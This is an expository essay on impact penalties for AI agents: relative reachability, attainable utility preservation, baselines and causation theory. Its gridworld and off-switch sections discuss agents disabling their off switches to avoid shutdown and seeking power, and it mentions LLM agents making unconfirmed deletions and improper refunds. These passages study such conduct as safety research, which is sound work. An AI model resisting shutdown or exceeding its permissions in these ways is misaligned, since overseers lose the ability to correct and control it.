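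Armstrong later traced the problem to the deviation measure rather than the baseline. The button's value is calculated on the assumption that the agent will do its best to press it, so the agent can change the penalty by changing how well it could do. The starting-state and initial inaction baselines give the agent a similar incentive. If the value were a fixed feature of the world, such as whether a vase is whole, the stepwise penalty would depend only on the previous and present states, like an ordinary reward. The agent would then gain nothing by restricting its later choices.

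### When chance is involved

In a world with chance events, skipping an action and running the world forward can give a different result by chance alone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of an agent standing still in a room while a person walks in and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. If the baseline state is a separate random draw, the vase is broken in the actual room and whole in the baseline with probability 0.1 × 0.9, so a penalty that counts only losses averages 0.09 for an agent that did nothing. The paper proposes comparing the actual world with the counterfactual in which the same chance events occur, so that the person stumbles in both or in neither. In a simulator, this means using the same random seed for both, but it is unclear how to do this elsewhere.

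Researchers ran into the same difficulty in 2026 when they tried to find out why language-model agents fail. In such an agent, a language model chooses one action after another, such as looking up an order and then issuing a refund. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete or replace one step of a recorded run, run the rest again and compare the results. These methods resemble the stepwise comparison, except that the agent keeps acting after the altered step.

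Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that redoing one step also redraws every later random step, which confounds the estimate of that step's effect. Suppose a support agent greets a customer, decides whether to grant an improper refund, which it does half the time, and then carries out the decision. In the recorded run, it granted the refund. If we redo the greeting, the agent also decides again, and the refund disappears in about half the replays, so the greeting seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah's remedy is to pick the latest step that clearly changes the outcome when redone. Here that is the decision, because redoing the final step leaves the refund in place. Using the same random numbers in each replay would isolate the effect of a single step, but Shah leaves this for later work because it is hard to do once the conversations diverge.

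*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) instead uses the agent's original action as a control. It restores a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substitutes a better action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action and subtracts that success rate from the new action's. If the new action leads to success four times out of five and the original once, the new action gets credit for 60 percentage points rather than 80.

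In simulation, sharing the random numbers is possible and makes a large difference. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, removed one firefighting agent's work from a single time step of a simulated fire. Putting water on a fire or clearing fuel cannot increase the burning in this simulator, so the agent's credit should never be negative. With shared random numbers it never was, but with separate ones it was negative in 47% of samples. The two methods still agree on average, because positive and negative errors cancel when the signed credits are averaged. In an impact penalty the errors would not cancel, because the summary function is applied to each comparison before averaging and either penalizes the error or ignores it. This is why the agent standing still in the room gets a penalty of 0.09.

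## Relative reachability

The vase cases so far have used invented values, such as 0.9 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) calculate the values from which states the agent can still reach. They do this in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, the first version of the paper on the stepwise penalty. Relative reachability is a deviation measure, so a designer can combine it with any of the three baselines.

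### From reachability to a penalty

The reachability of a target state $y$ from a state $x$ is the highest expected discount the agent can achieve in getting from one to the other:

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor that can differ from the one for rewards. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state three steps away has reachability 0.729, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. If the best policy has an even chance of arriving in two steps and otherwise never arrives, the reachability is 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405. As $\gamma_r$ approaches 1, travel time matters less, and reachability approaches the highest probability of ever arriving.

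Simple unreachability, $1 - R(s; s')$, has only one target, the baseline state. Relative reachability takes every state in turn as the target and averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

The current state is $s$, the baseline state is $s'$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. This is the value-difference formula with one source of value for each state, equal weights and a summary function that counts only losses.

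Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with two vases, say a blue one and a green one, that nobody can mend once broken. The world has four states: both vases whole, only the blue one broken, only the green one broken, and both broken. Suppose both are whole in the baseline state, and ignore travel time.

| Current state | States still within reach | Relative reachability penalty | Unreachability penalty |
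|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue vase broken | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both broken | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Under simple unreachability, an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking the other. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of a cook who has to break an egg. Once the egg is broken, the starting state can never be reached again, so the penalty is no higher if the cook also sets the kitchen on fire.

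Relative reachability does better, but further damage soon adds little to the penalty. Each breakage halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$. In a room with a hundred vases, the first ten breakages add 0.999 to the penalty and the other ninety together add less than 0.001. This happens because the measure counts all complete states equally. Krakovna mentioned in the AXRP interview that the targets can also be sets of states. If each vase had one target, the set of all states in which that vase is whole, every breakage would add the same penalty.

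### The Box experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested this sensitivity to size in the grid world with a box in the agent's way. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A route two moves longer pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still move it. The researchers gave each run a score that the agent did not see, which was its reward minus 10 if the box ended up in the corner. The longer route scores 43 and the shorter one 35.

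With undiscounted relative reachability, agents learned the longer route for every penalty weight between 0.05 and 2. No weight worked with simple unreachability, because below a threshold the agents always pushed the box into the corner, and above it their performance had not settled after 20,000 episodes.

Simple unreachability fails here because any push makes the starting state unreachable. After pushing the box right, the agent can go round and push it back, but it ends up on the wrong side of the box. The penalty is 1 whichever way the agent pushes the box. Relative reachability distinguishes a push to the right from a push into a corner, because once the box is in a corner, every state with the box elsewhere is unreachable.

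The researchers also tried a direct distance, which adds up the differences in the coordinates of the agent and the box. It failed too, because pushing the box down or to the right changes its position by the same amount, and going round to put it back would take as many moves as walking to the goal. They expected the distance penalty to succeed if the goal were much further away, because the penalty for a misplaced box would then have time to build up.

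### Two kinds of "what if"

The formula combines two suppositions. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Reachability is about what the agent could do from now on if it did its best to get to $y$. The formula evaluates reachability from both the current state and the baseline state. A loss of 1 for some $y$ means that the agent could have got to $y$ from the baseline state but cannot get there from the current state.

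Only the first supposition tests for dependence. In it, we suppose that the agent had not done something it did, and compare the results. The second leaves the past unchanged and covers every policy the agent might adopt. It makes the dependence test apply to an ability of the agent rather than to an event such as a breakage.

The reason for measuring abilities is that people may want other things from the agent later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from this idea and derives almost the same measure. Its agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete a random future task, which is to reach some goal state. To stop the agent from protecting options that would have disappeared anyway, the paper adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. The reward arrives only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the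 reference agent $n'$, the reward is $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$, and for a deterministic world

$$\max\big(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\, 0\big) = \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{\max(n, n')}$$

The left side is the relative reachability penalty for that goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $n' = 2$ and $n = 5$, it is 0.81 − 0.59 = 0.22. The paper uses the initial inaction baseline, so the agent cannot affect $n'$, and lowering the penalty is the same as raising the reward. In the interview, Krakovna accepted the consequence that it would not matter whether the vase broke if nobody had any further use for the room.

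The abilities an agent loses need not match the changes it causes. An agent that walks through a one-way door can no longer reach any state in which it is back in the first room, although nothing in the room has changed. By contrast, breaking a vase that the agent can mend incurs no penalty without discounting. If mending takes three steps and $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the reachability of an unbroken vase falls by 0.271.

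In the Sushi environment, the agent caused an event without losing an ability. In a small fraction of episodes with the initial inaction baseline, it accidentally pushed the dish off the belt, so the diner didn't get to eat it. The agent had no reason to put the dish back, because it could still reach the state in which the diner has eaten.

An ability in this sense also ignores negative rewards. Krakovna and colleagues note that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if the step would incur a large negative reward. They suggest adding a term for such rewards and giving more weight to states that people value more. Krakovna later said that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about human preferences. Her example was an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which is harmless unless the water was special in some way.

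### Can an agent produce a lost ability?

It is hard to see how production could apply to a lost ability. Hall argues that nothing can produce an omission, on the modest assumption that, under the laws of nature, nothing would happen later if nothing were happening now. For example, if no kiss occurs at a certain place and time, there would still have been no kiss had no events occurred beforehand. The empty set of events is therefore sufficient for the absence of the kiss, so no larger set can be minimally sufficient for it. Since producers are members of minimally sufficient sets, nothing produces the absence.

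Hall doesn't discuss abilities, but the argument seems to carry over to them. Losing the ability to reach $y$ means that no course of action open to the agent leads there any more. This is a fact about what is missing from the agent's possible futures, and it would hold even if nothing were happening in the world.

Another productive theory of causation gives the same result. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe describes an account on which causal processes and interactions, defined by conserved quantities such as energy, must link a cause to its effect. Such a process runs from the agent's arm to the pieces of the vase, but not to the fact that the agent will never again put flowers in the vase.

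Dependence does not have this difficulty. Hall allows it to hold between facts of any kind, including negative ones, and we can naturally say that the agent would still have been able to use the vase if it had done nothing.

In simple cases, we can reasonably say that an agent "produced" a loss if it produced the event that caused the loss. The vase is out of use because it broke, so whoever broke it produced the loss. But this test is an addition to the formula, which contains the reachabilities and not the events that caused them to change.

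The two methods can also disagree. Suppose either of two keys opens a storeroom. A visitor drops one down a drain, and later the agent drops the other. If the agent had done nothing, the second key would still open the door, so relative reachability attributes the whole loss of access to the agent. Tracing the events attributes the loss of one key to the visitor and the other to the agent, and neither loss alone would have prevented access.

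The penalty also depends on facts unrelated to how the agent broke something. In the room with two vases, the penalty for breaking the blue one is 0.5 if the green one is whole. If a visitor has already broken the green one, only two states were reachable to begin with, and the penalty for the same blow to the blue vase is 0.25. On Hall's account, what has happened to another vase makes no difference to whether the blow is productive.

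### A breakage brought forward

In the backup case, the agent breaks a vase that a cat would have broken in the same time step, and there is no penalty with either inaction baseline. Now suppose the cat would have broken it $m$ steps later. For a single target state in which the vase is whole, reachability is 1 until the vase breaks and 0 afterwards, since nobody can mend the vase. The table uses the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $m = 3$.

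| Noops after the blow | Weight | Whole vase, as things are | Whole vase, without the blow | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0 | 1 | 0.081 |
| 3 or more | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.271 |

The full penalty for a vase that would otherwise have lasted for ever is 1, so the agent pays about 27% of it. In general the share is

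$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\gamma^k = 1 - \gamma^m$$

The penalty is zero when the cat is as quick as the agent, 0.65 when the cat is ten steps behind, and close to 1 when it is fifty steps behind. It measures how much sooner the agent made the loss happen. The designer decides how much a given delay matters by choosing $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for a head start of three steps is only 0.03.

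With the initial inaction baseline and no rollouts, the agent instead receives a penalty of 1 at each of the three steps, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. This is exactly ten times as much, and a different penalty weight would remove the difference.

As in the case of Suzy and Billy, one can ask whether an early breakage and a late one are the same event. The breakage that actually occurred depends entirely on the agent if they are different events, and not at all if they are the same. Calculating the penalty doesn't require answering this question, because the penalty depends only on whether the vase would have been usable at each moment.

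Even where the relative reachability formula measures dependence, an event can depend on the agent without adding to the penalty. Hall takes an example from Jonathan Bennett in which heavy rain falls in April and lightning sets a forest on fire in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned down in May. Hall accepts that the June fire depends on the rain, since otherwise there would have been no forest left to burn, but he denies that the rain helped to produce it. If an agent had watered the forest instead, the June fire would depend on the agent. Relative reachability would impose no penalty for the fire, because the agent could use the forest for a month longer than if it had done nothing, and at no time would it be less able to use it.

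### The removed barrier

Rollouts have the opposite effect when the agent lifts a box out of the path of a ball. Suppose the ball hits the vase three steps later. As with the vase on the conveyor belt, a stepwise comparison without rollouts finds no loss, while one with rollouts gives a penalty of $\gamma^3 = 0.729$.

| Case, stepwise baseline | Without rollouts | With rollouts, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
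| Backup, cat strikes in the same step | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, cat would strike three steps later | 1 | 0.271 |
| Removed barrier, ball arrives three steps later | 0 | 0.729 |

Without rollouts, the comparison still measures dependence, but only over a single step, so it ignores a cat three steps away. The lower two rows of that column can be misleading on their own, because they match what a penalty on production would give. The agent is penalized in full for the vase it broke and not at all for the vase the ball broke. The top row shows that the penalty isn't on production, because the agent produces the breakage there too and isn't penalized. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the column with rollouts approaches 0, 0 and 1, the same results as a test for whether the vase would have broken eventually.

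In these figures, the vase counts as within reach until it breaks. The original definition of relative reachability uses complete states as targets, so it can register some losses earlier. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building, and concludes that a stepwise penalty misses the breakage unless it includes rollouts. That is true of a penalty on the vase's present condition. But once the vase is falling and the agent can't catch it, no policy leads to a state in which it stands whole on a shelf. Relative reachability therefore penalizes the loss of those states as soon as the agent lets go.

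Relative reachability therefore needs rollouts mainly for harm that the agent could still prevent. If the agent has time to put the box back in front of the ball, states with an intact vase are still reachable, and only a rollout accounts for the possibility that the agent may leave the box where it is. If the agent doesn't have time, the penalty for lifting the box is immediate.

### What comes from the baseline and what from the deviation measure

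The first set of experiments varied the two parts separately, which separates their effects. "Inaction" in the table means the initial inaction baseline. Relative reachability is undiscounted.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Box | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Distance | Inaction | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
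| Distance | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unreachability | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

In the Sushi environment, the results depended on the baseline. This was also mostly true in the later version of the experiment, except with unreachability. In Box, the results depended on the deviation measure, since only relative reachability kept the box out of the corner, and it did so with either baseline. In Vase, the agent put the vase back on the belt only when the deviation measure was a distance and the baseline was inaction. A distance is the same in both directions, so the agent is penalized as much for preventing a breakage as for causing one.

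The verdicts on the four vase cases also depend on the baseline in some respects and on the deviation measure in others. If the vase is broken in both the current state and the baseline state, there is no difference in it for any deviation measure to measure. The baseline therefore explains why the penalty is zero for the bystander and for the equally quick cat, and why the agent is penalized when it has removed a barrier. The deviation measure explains the size of the penalty, why there is none when the agent delays a loss, and how long before the breakage the penalty can apply. The share of 0.271 depends on both, because the three steps come from the baseline and the discount from the rollout.

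### Outside small grids

Relative reachability in its full form requires the agent to know every state and how to get from each one to every other. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in environments much larger than a grid world. They propose using a sample of representative states and giving partial credit when the agent can get close to a target without reaching it exactly. An agent that is still exploring would also receive no penalty for making states unreachable if it hasn't discovered them yet. Lindner and colleagues observe that practical versions of the related penalties already use a sample of reachability tasks.

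Recent work on language models that operate software tools avoids the calculation. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites relative reachability as an earlier treatment of the same concern, but in its simulated office the designer labels each tool in advance. A tool is "destructive" if it makes a change that nobody can undo, and the agent must get the user's confirmation before using it. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. Before training, the model made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation in one set of tests. Training taught it to ask, but this carried over only partly to tools it had not seen.

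The confirmation rule has no baseline, so an agent must ask before deleting a file even if a scheduled clean-up is about to delete it. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline would reduce the penalty for the deletion, because the file would be lost even if the agent did nothing.

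## Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) depends on how well an agent could still pursue other goals. It includes relative reachability, which depends on which states the agent can still get to, as a special case. Turner and colleagues designed AUP for cases where designers get a reward wrong at first and correct it later. Suppose a factory robot breaks an expensive machine because its reward left the machine out. Rewriting the reward won't bring the machine back. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one too, even if nobody has written it down yet.

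### The formula

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which need not have anything to do with the agent's task. Each has a Q-function:

$$Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big]$$

This is the expected discounted total of reward $R_i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards does whatever earns the most $R_i$. The next state is $s'$, and $V_i(s')$ is the highest expected total from there. Writing $\varnothing$ for the noop, the penalty for an action is

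$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it by the total auxiliary reward the agent could expect after a noop. The agent then receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, written $\beta$ in the earlier formulas. Doubling every auxiliary reward now makes no difference. The scaling also gives $\lambda$ a natural upper limit in small test worlds where reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Once the episode is over, the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward, so the fraction equals 1 and the agent nets $1 - \lambda$ for finishing. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it never finishes.

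Both Q-values are for the same state and differ in one action, so the formula tests for dependence on that action, as the stepwise inaction baseline does. The noop always has a penalty of zero.

The formula also averages over chance events before subtracting, so an agent that stands still while a clumsy visitor walks past a vase has no penalty. Comparing two separate random draws instead gave it an average penalty of 0.09. But because of the averaging, an action with a one-in-ten chance of breaking a vase has the same penalty whether or not the vase breaks, so the penalty measures how the agent's prospects depend on the action rather than how the eventual outcome does.

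### After the noop

In $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can. This makes the comparison quite different from one with an agent that stays idle.

Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which a vase is whole, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so a vase that lasts forever gives a discounted return of 10. The agent breaks the vase, which a cat would otherwise have broken three steps later. After a single noop, an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal could still shoo the cat away, so $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is 10. The penalty is also 10, the same as it would be with no cat. The cat lowers the penalty only if the agent could not have stopped it.

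Inaction rollouts change this by making the imagined agent wait longer. Turner and colleagues compare the Q-values at the ninth time step, after the cat has struck. Krakovna and colleagues' weighted average falls in between.

| What would have happened to the vase | One-step comparison | Weighted rollouts | Comparison at step nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat breaks it in the same step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
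| Cat breaks it three steps later, and the agent couldn't stop it | 2.71 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Cat breaks it three steps later, but the agent could stop it | 10 | 2.71 | 0 |
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the third row, the breakage does not depend on the agent in the long run, because the cat would have broken the vase if the agent had done nothing. But the blow does remove the agent's chance to save the vase. The one-step comparison counts that loss in full, while the comparison at step nine does not count it at all.

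The imagined effort can also lower the agent's penalty. As with relative reachability, the one-step penalty for lifting a box out of a ball's path is almost zero if the agent has time to put it back. With nine steps of noops, the ball breaks the vase and the penalty is 10.

### Gains and the off switch

AUP penalizes an agent for becoming better at an auxiliary goal as well as for becoming worse. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this looks odd, since nobody minds an agent getting better at the right goal. They penalize gains because designers must also be able to correct the agent. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides in the factory keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

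Turner and colleagues give an example of an agent that has two steps to disable its off switch. Disabling it at the first step had a penalty of 1 under the one-step comparison and $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$ under the comparison with shutdown. The first penalty is small because they put the value of waiting a step at $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 249$. We can put these figures into the full formula, using the paper's weight of 0.67 and a task reward of 1. Scaling divides the penalties by 249. Under the one-step comparison, disabling the switch reduces the agent's reward by only 0.003, and finishing the task nets 0.33, so the agent disables the switch. Under the comparison with shutdown, disabling it reduces the reward by 0.67, which brings the total to about −0.34. The agent therefore does better to let itself be shut down, for a total of 0.

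An agent that disables its off switch prevents the switch from stopping it, which is double prevention. Everything the agent does afterwards depends on this act, but the act does not produce it, because the agent's motors and program just keep running. This is the removed-barrier case, with the agent as both the ball and the remover of the barrier. A penalty on production would count the damage to the switch, but no more than damage to any other small device. It would count the agent's continued running as an effect only if it treated double prevention as production, as some philosophers do in the catapult case. Designers who want agents to accept shutdown therefore have a strong reason to measure dependence.

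Penalizing gains also has a cost, since the formula treats unlocking a storeroom in the same way as escaping shutdown.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds in a study that appeared at a conference in 2020. Each world offers the agent one tempting side effect:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner on the way to the goal.
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
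- Correction: disabling an off switch that would end the episode.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- Interference: blocking a pallet that is moving towards a person.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers also kept a score that the agent never saw, and subtracted 2 from it if the agent caused the side effect. Each of the 30 auxiliary reward functions gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agents learned the auxiliary Q-values over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. Most of the agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. A "model-free" version had no such model and used only the one-step comparison. The researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials.

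The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome. The three variants in the last rows each change one feature of AUP.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
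| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, initial inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The model-free agent failed in Correction for the reason given in the worked example. It left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, and at that weight it would not have finished its task anyway.

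The results support the stepwise baseline and penalizing absolute change more than they support AUP over relative reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it also used both. They think AUP's main advantage is that it requires little computation, because it needs only one Q-function for each auxiliary goal, and five random goals were enough in Options. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, one would expect to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that protected the crate.

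### Two sets of off-switch results

Krakovna and colleagues tested their own penalties in the same off-switch environment. The next table shows their results for relative reachability and attainable utility alongside those of Turner and colleagues.

| Baseline | Changes penalized | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Losses | Left the switch alone | Not tested |
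| Starting state | Gains and losses | Left the switch alone | Disabled it |
| Initial inaction | Losses | Disabled it | Disabled it |
| Initial inaction | Gains and losses | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Stepwise with rollouts | Losses | Not tested | Disabled it |
| Stepwise with rollouts | Gains and losses | Not tested | Left the switch alone |

The two studies report the same result with the initial-inaction baseline but different results with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their starting-state agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it, since an agent that is still running can do about as much as it could at the start. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights up to 300 and kept the best, while Turner and colleagues used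 0.67 and found that their starting-state agent also left the switch alone with a weight above 1. Either way, the agent is not shut down in the starting state, so this baseline can protect the switch only as it would any other object that the agent should not alter.

Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing gains did not have the same benefit in an older test environment, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

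### Which vase cases the experiments cover

Correction has the same structure as the removed-barrier case, and AUP with rollouts penalizes the agent in Correction, as a measure of dependence should. Interference resembles the bystander case, because the pallet would reach the person whatever route the agent took. The researchers used it to test whether the agent would step in. They did not report a penalty for the pallet's arrival, but that penalty is zero under the stepwise baseline.

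In Options and Damage, the harm both depends on the agent and results from a chain of events that the agent started, so we cannot use these worlds to tell the two relations apart. Offset comes closer to separating them, because the breakage does not depend on the agent's whole course of action, but it still depends on the agent's last action, so AUP treats it like any other breakage.

None of the five worlds contains a second cause ready to do the same damage at the same moment, like the cat in the backup case, or tests whether an agent is penalized for starting an accident and then averting it. The answers for those two cases come from the formula alone. If the cat is equally quick, the agent gets no penalty, as under the other inaction penalties. In the averted case, the one-step comparison assumes that an agent trying to protect the vase would catch it, so neither the push nor the catch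 need carry a large penalty if the catch is easy. But the catch is penalized if it is the last chance to save the vase, because one noop would let the vase fall.

### A vase on the other side of the planet

An outcome can both depend on an agent and be brought about by it without adding to the penalty. Alex Turner made this point in a comment on Krakovna's forum post on baselines, writing that if an agent breaks a vase on the other side of the planet, the vase will "never show up in optimal value calculations".

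Suppose the agent sends a command that makes a machine on another continent drop a vase. $V_i$ reflects only the best plan for each auxiliary goal, and hardly any of those plans would involve a trip to that vase. Discounting shrinks any remaining effect, since with $\gamma = 0.996$ a reward 5,000 steps away counts for about two billionths of its value. The penalty is therefore close to zero, even though the vase would be intact if the agent had done nothing.

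This assumes that the auxiliary goals reward things the agent encounters or does. In the gridworlds, each complete state had its own random reward, so a change anywhere could alter the Q-values, but that method is infeasible in a world of realistic size. A designer could add an auxiliary reward for each step on which the distant vase is intact, wherever the agent is. But the designer would have to think of the vase in advance, and impact penalties were meant to make it unnecessary to list what to protect.

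Turner gave the example to explain his priorities. He thinks impact measures have two purposes, to stop very capable AI systems from seizing power and to prevent side effects such as broken vases. He called the second "a lost cause" without the first, at least if the agent is superhuman. He also expected that preventing every bad side effect would require telling the agent what kinds of things matter to people, while limiting its power would not.

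This reflects Turner's argument, made as TurnTrout in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), that impact happens to agents and not to the world itself. Jumbling up stars that nobody could ever reach would change the universe hugely, but it wouldn't matter to us. On this view, ignoring some changes is not a defect in AUP. The distant vase is a harder case, because its owner does lose something. AUP leaves that loss out because it uses the AI's own abilities as a stand-in for everyone else's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also observes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options.

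An experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* shows how far the two can come apart. Its gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The penalty is a version of AUP that counts only losses:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(Q_i(s,\varnothing) - Q_i(s,a),\, 0\big)$$

In one layout, a vat with a person trapped inside stands on the agent's shortest route. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat to save time and happened to free the person in about 99% of episodes. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. The researchers then added a reward for improving the person's prospects, estimated by applying the same Q-functions to the person's position, and the rate rose to 99.8%. The penalty and the new reward both measure dependence because they compare one action with a noop,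 but the penalty counts changes in the agent's abilities, while the reward counts changes in the person's.

The off-switch result is encouraging about power-seeking, but Turner does not regard AUP as a solution. Turner (2022) writes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that it offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. The thesis helps to explain why a shutdown affects an agent's ability to achieve random auxiliary goals. It proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. Avoiding shutdown therefore improves the agent's prospects for most goals, including most that a designer might draw at random.

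### Larger environments

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended AUP from worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, which has billions. They averaged the penalty over the auxiliary goals, left out the scaling term and, in their main tests, used a single auxiliary goal. For that goal's reward, they used the output of a neural network trained on 100,000 views of the game, collected by acting at random, to compress each view into a single number. They did not choose this reward to protect the game's fragile green patterns.

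On four tasks, AUP agents caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. The most striking result came from levels with random spawners, where AUP cut side effects to 39% and raised the task reward by 11%. On those levels, a penalty on differences from the starting state usually stopped the agent from earning any reward. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one, which surprised the researchers. They named effects far from the agent as a problem for later work.

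The test measured a different kind of dependence from the one the penalty measures. To score side effects, the researchers compared the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have resulted if the level had evolved naturally for the same number of steps. This is close to the initial inaction baseline, so the score reflects what depends on the agent's whole course of action, while AUP compares single actions. An agent that destroyed a pattern and rebuilt it exactly would get a perfect score but could incur penalties along the way. The good results therefore suggest that the two kinds of dependence usually occur together in SafeLife, perhaps because agents seldom repair what they break.

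### Comparing with the present

A commenter on Krakovna's post suggested comparing the result of an action with the current state rather than with the result of doing nothing. Turner liked the idea but replied that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now, so letting itself be switched off would count as a large change.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a comparison of this kind. The aim is corrigibility, meaning that an AI system stays open to correction and shutdown. The agent doesn't observe the true state and works with a belief $b$, a probability for each possible state. After the agent acts and sees the human's response, it predicts a new belief $b'$, and the penalty is

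$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big|\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[u_i(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}\big[u_i(S)\big]\Big|$$

Each $u_i$ scores the state itself, not what the agent could go on to achieve. For example, one $u_i$ can be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent disables a working switch, that score drops to 0 at once, so the penalty registers the change without a rollout.

Nayebi calls the reference point inaction, but defines inaction as leaving the world as it is. Doing nothing has that result only if nothing else is changing the world. If a visitor breaks a vase while the agent acts, the belief changes and the penalty includes the breakage, just as it would if the designer reset the starting state at every step. In a changing world, this version therefore measures change rather than dependence or production. Turner's worry about shutdown is less serious here because Nayebi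 weights deference to the human more heavily than the impact penalty.

### General scoring functions

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by Overman and Bayati, appeared in May 2026 and adapts AUP to agents built on language models. Nobody can calculate optimal Q-values for such an agent, so the method accepts any function $q_i$ that gives an action a number, including a smaller language model's opinion. Overman and Bayati call these functions overseers. The penalty is

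$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action, which need not be a noop. The agent picks the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t \Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of the action's usefulness.

The weight changes as the agent works. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of failure $\alpha$, and after each action the system sets

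$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

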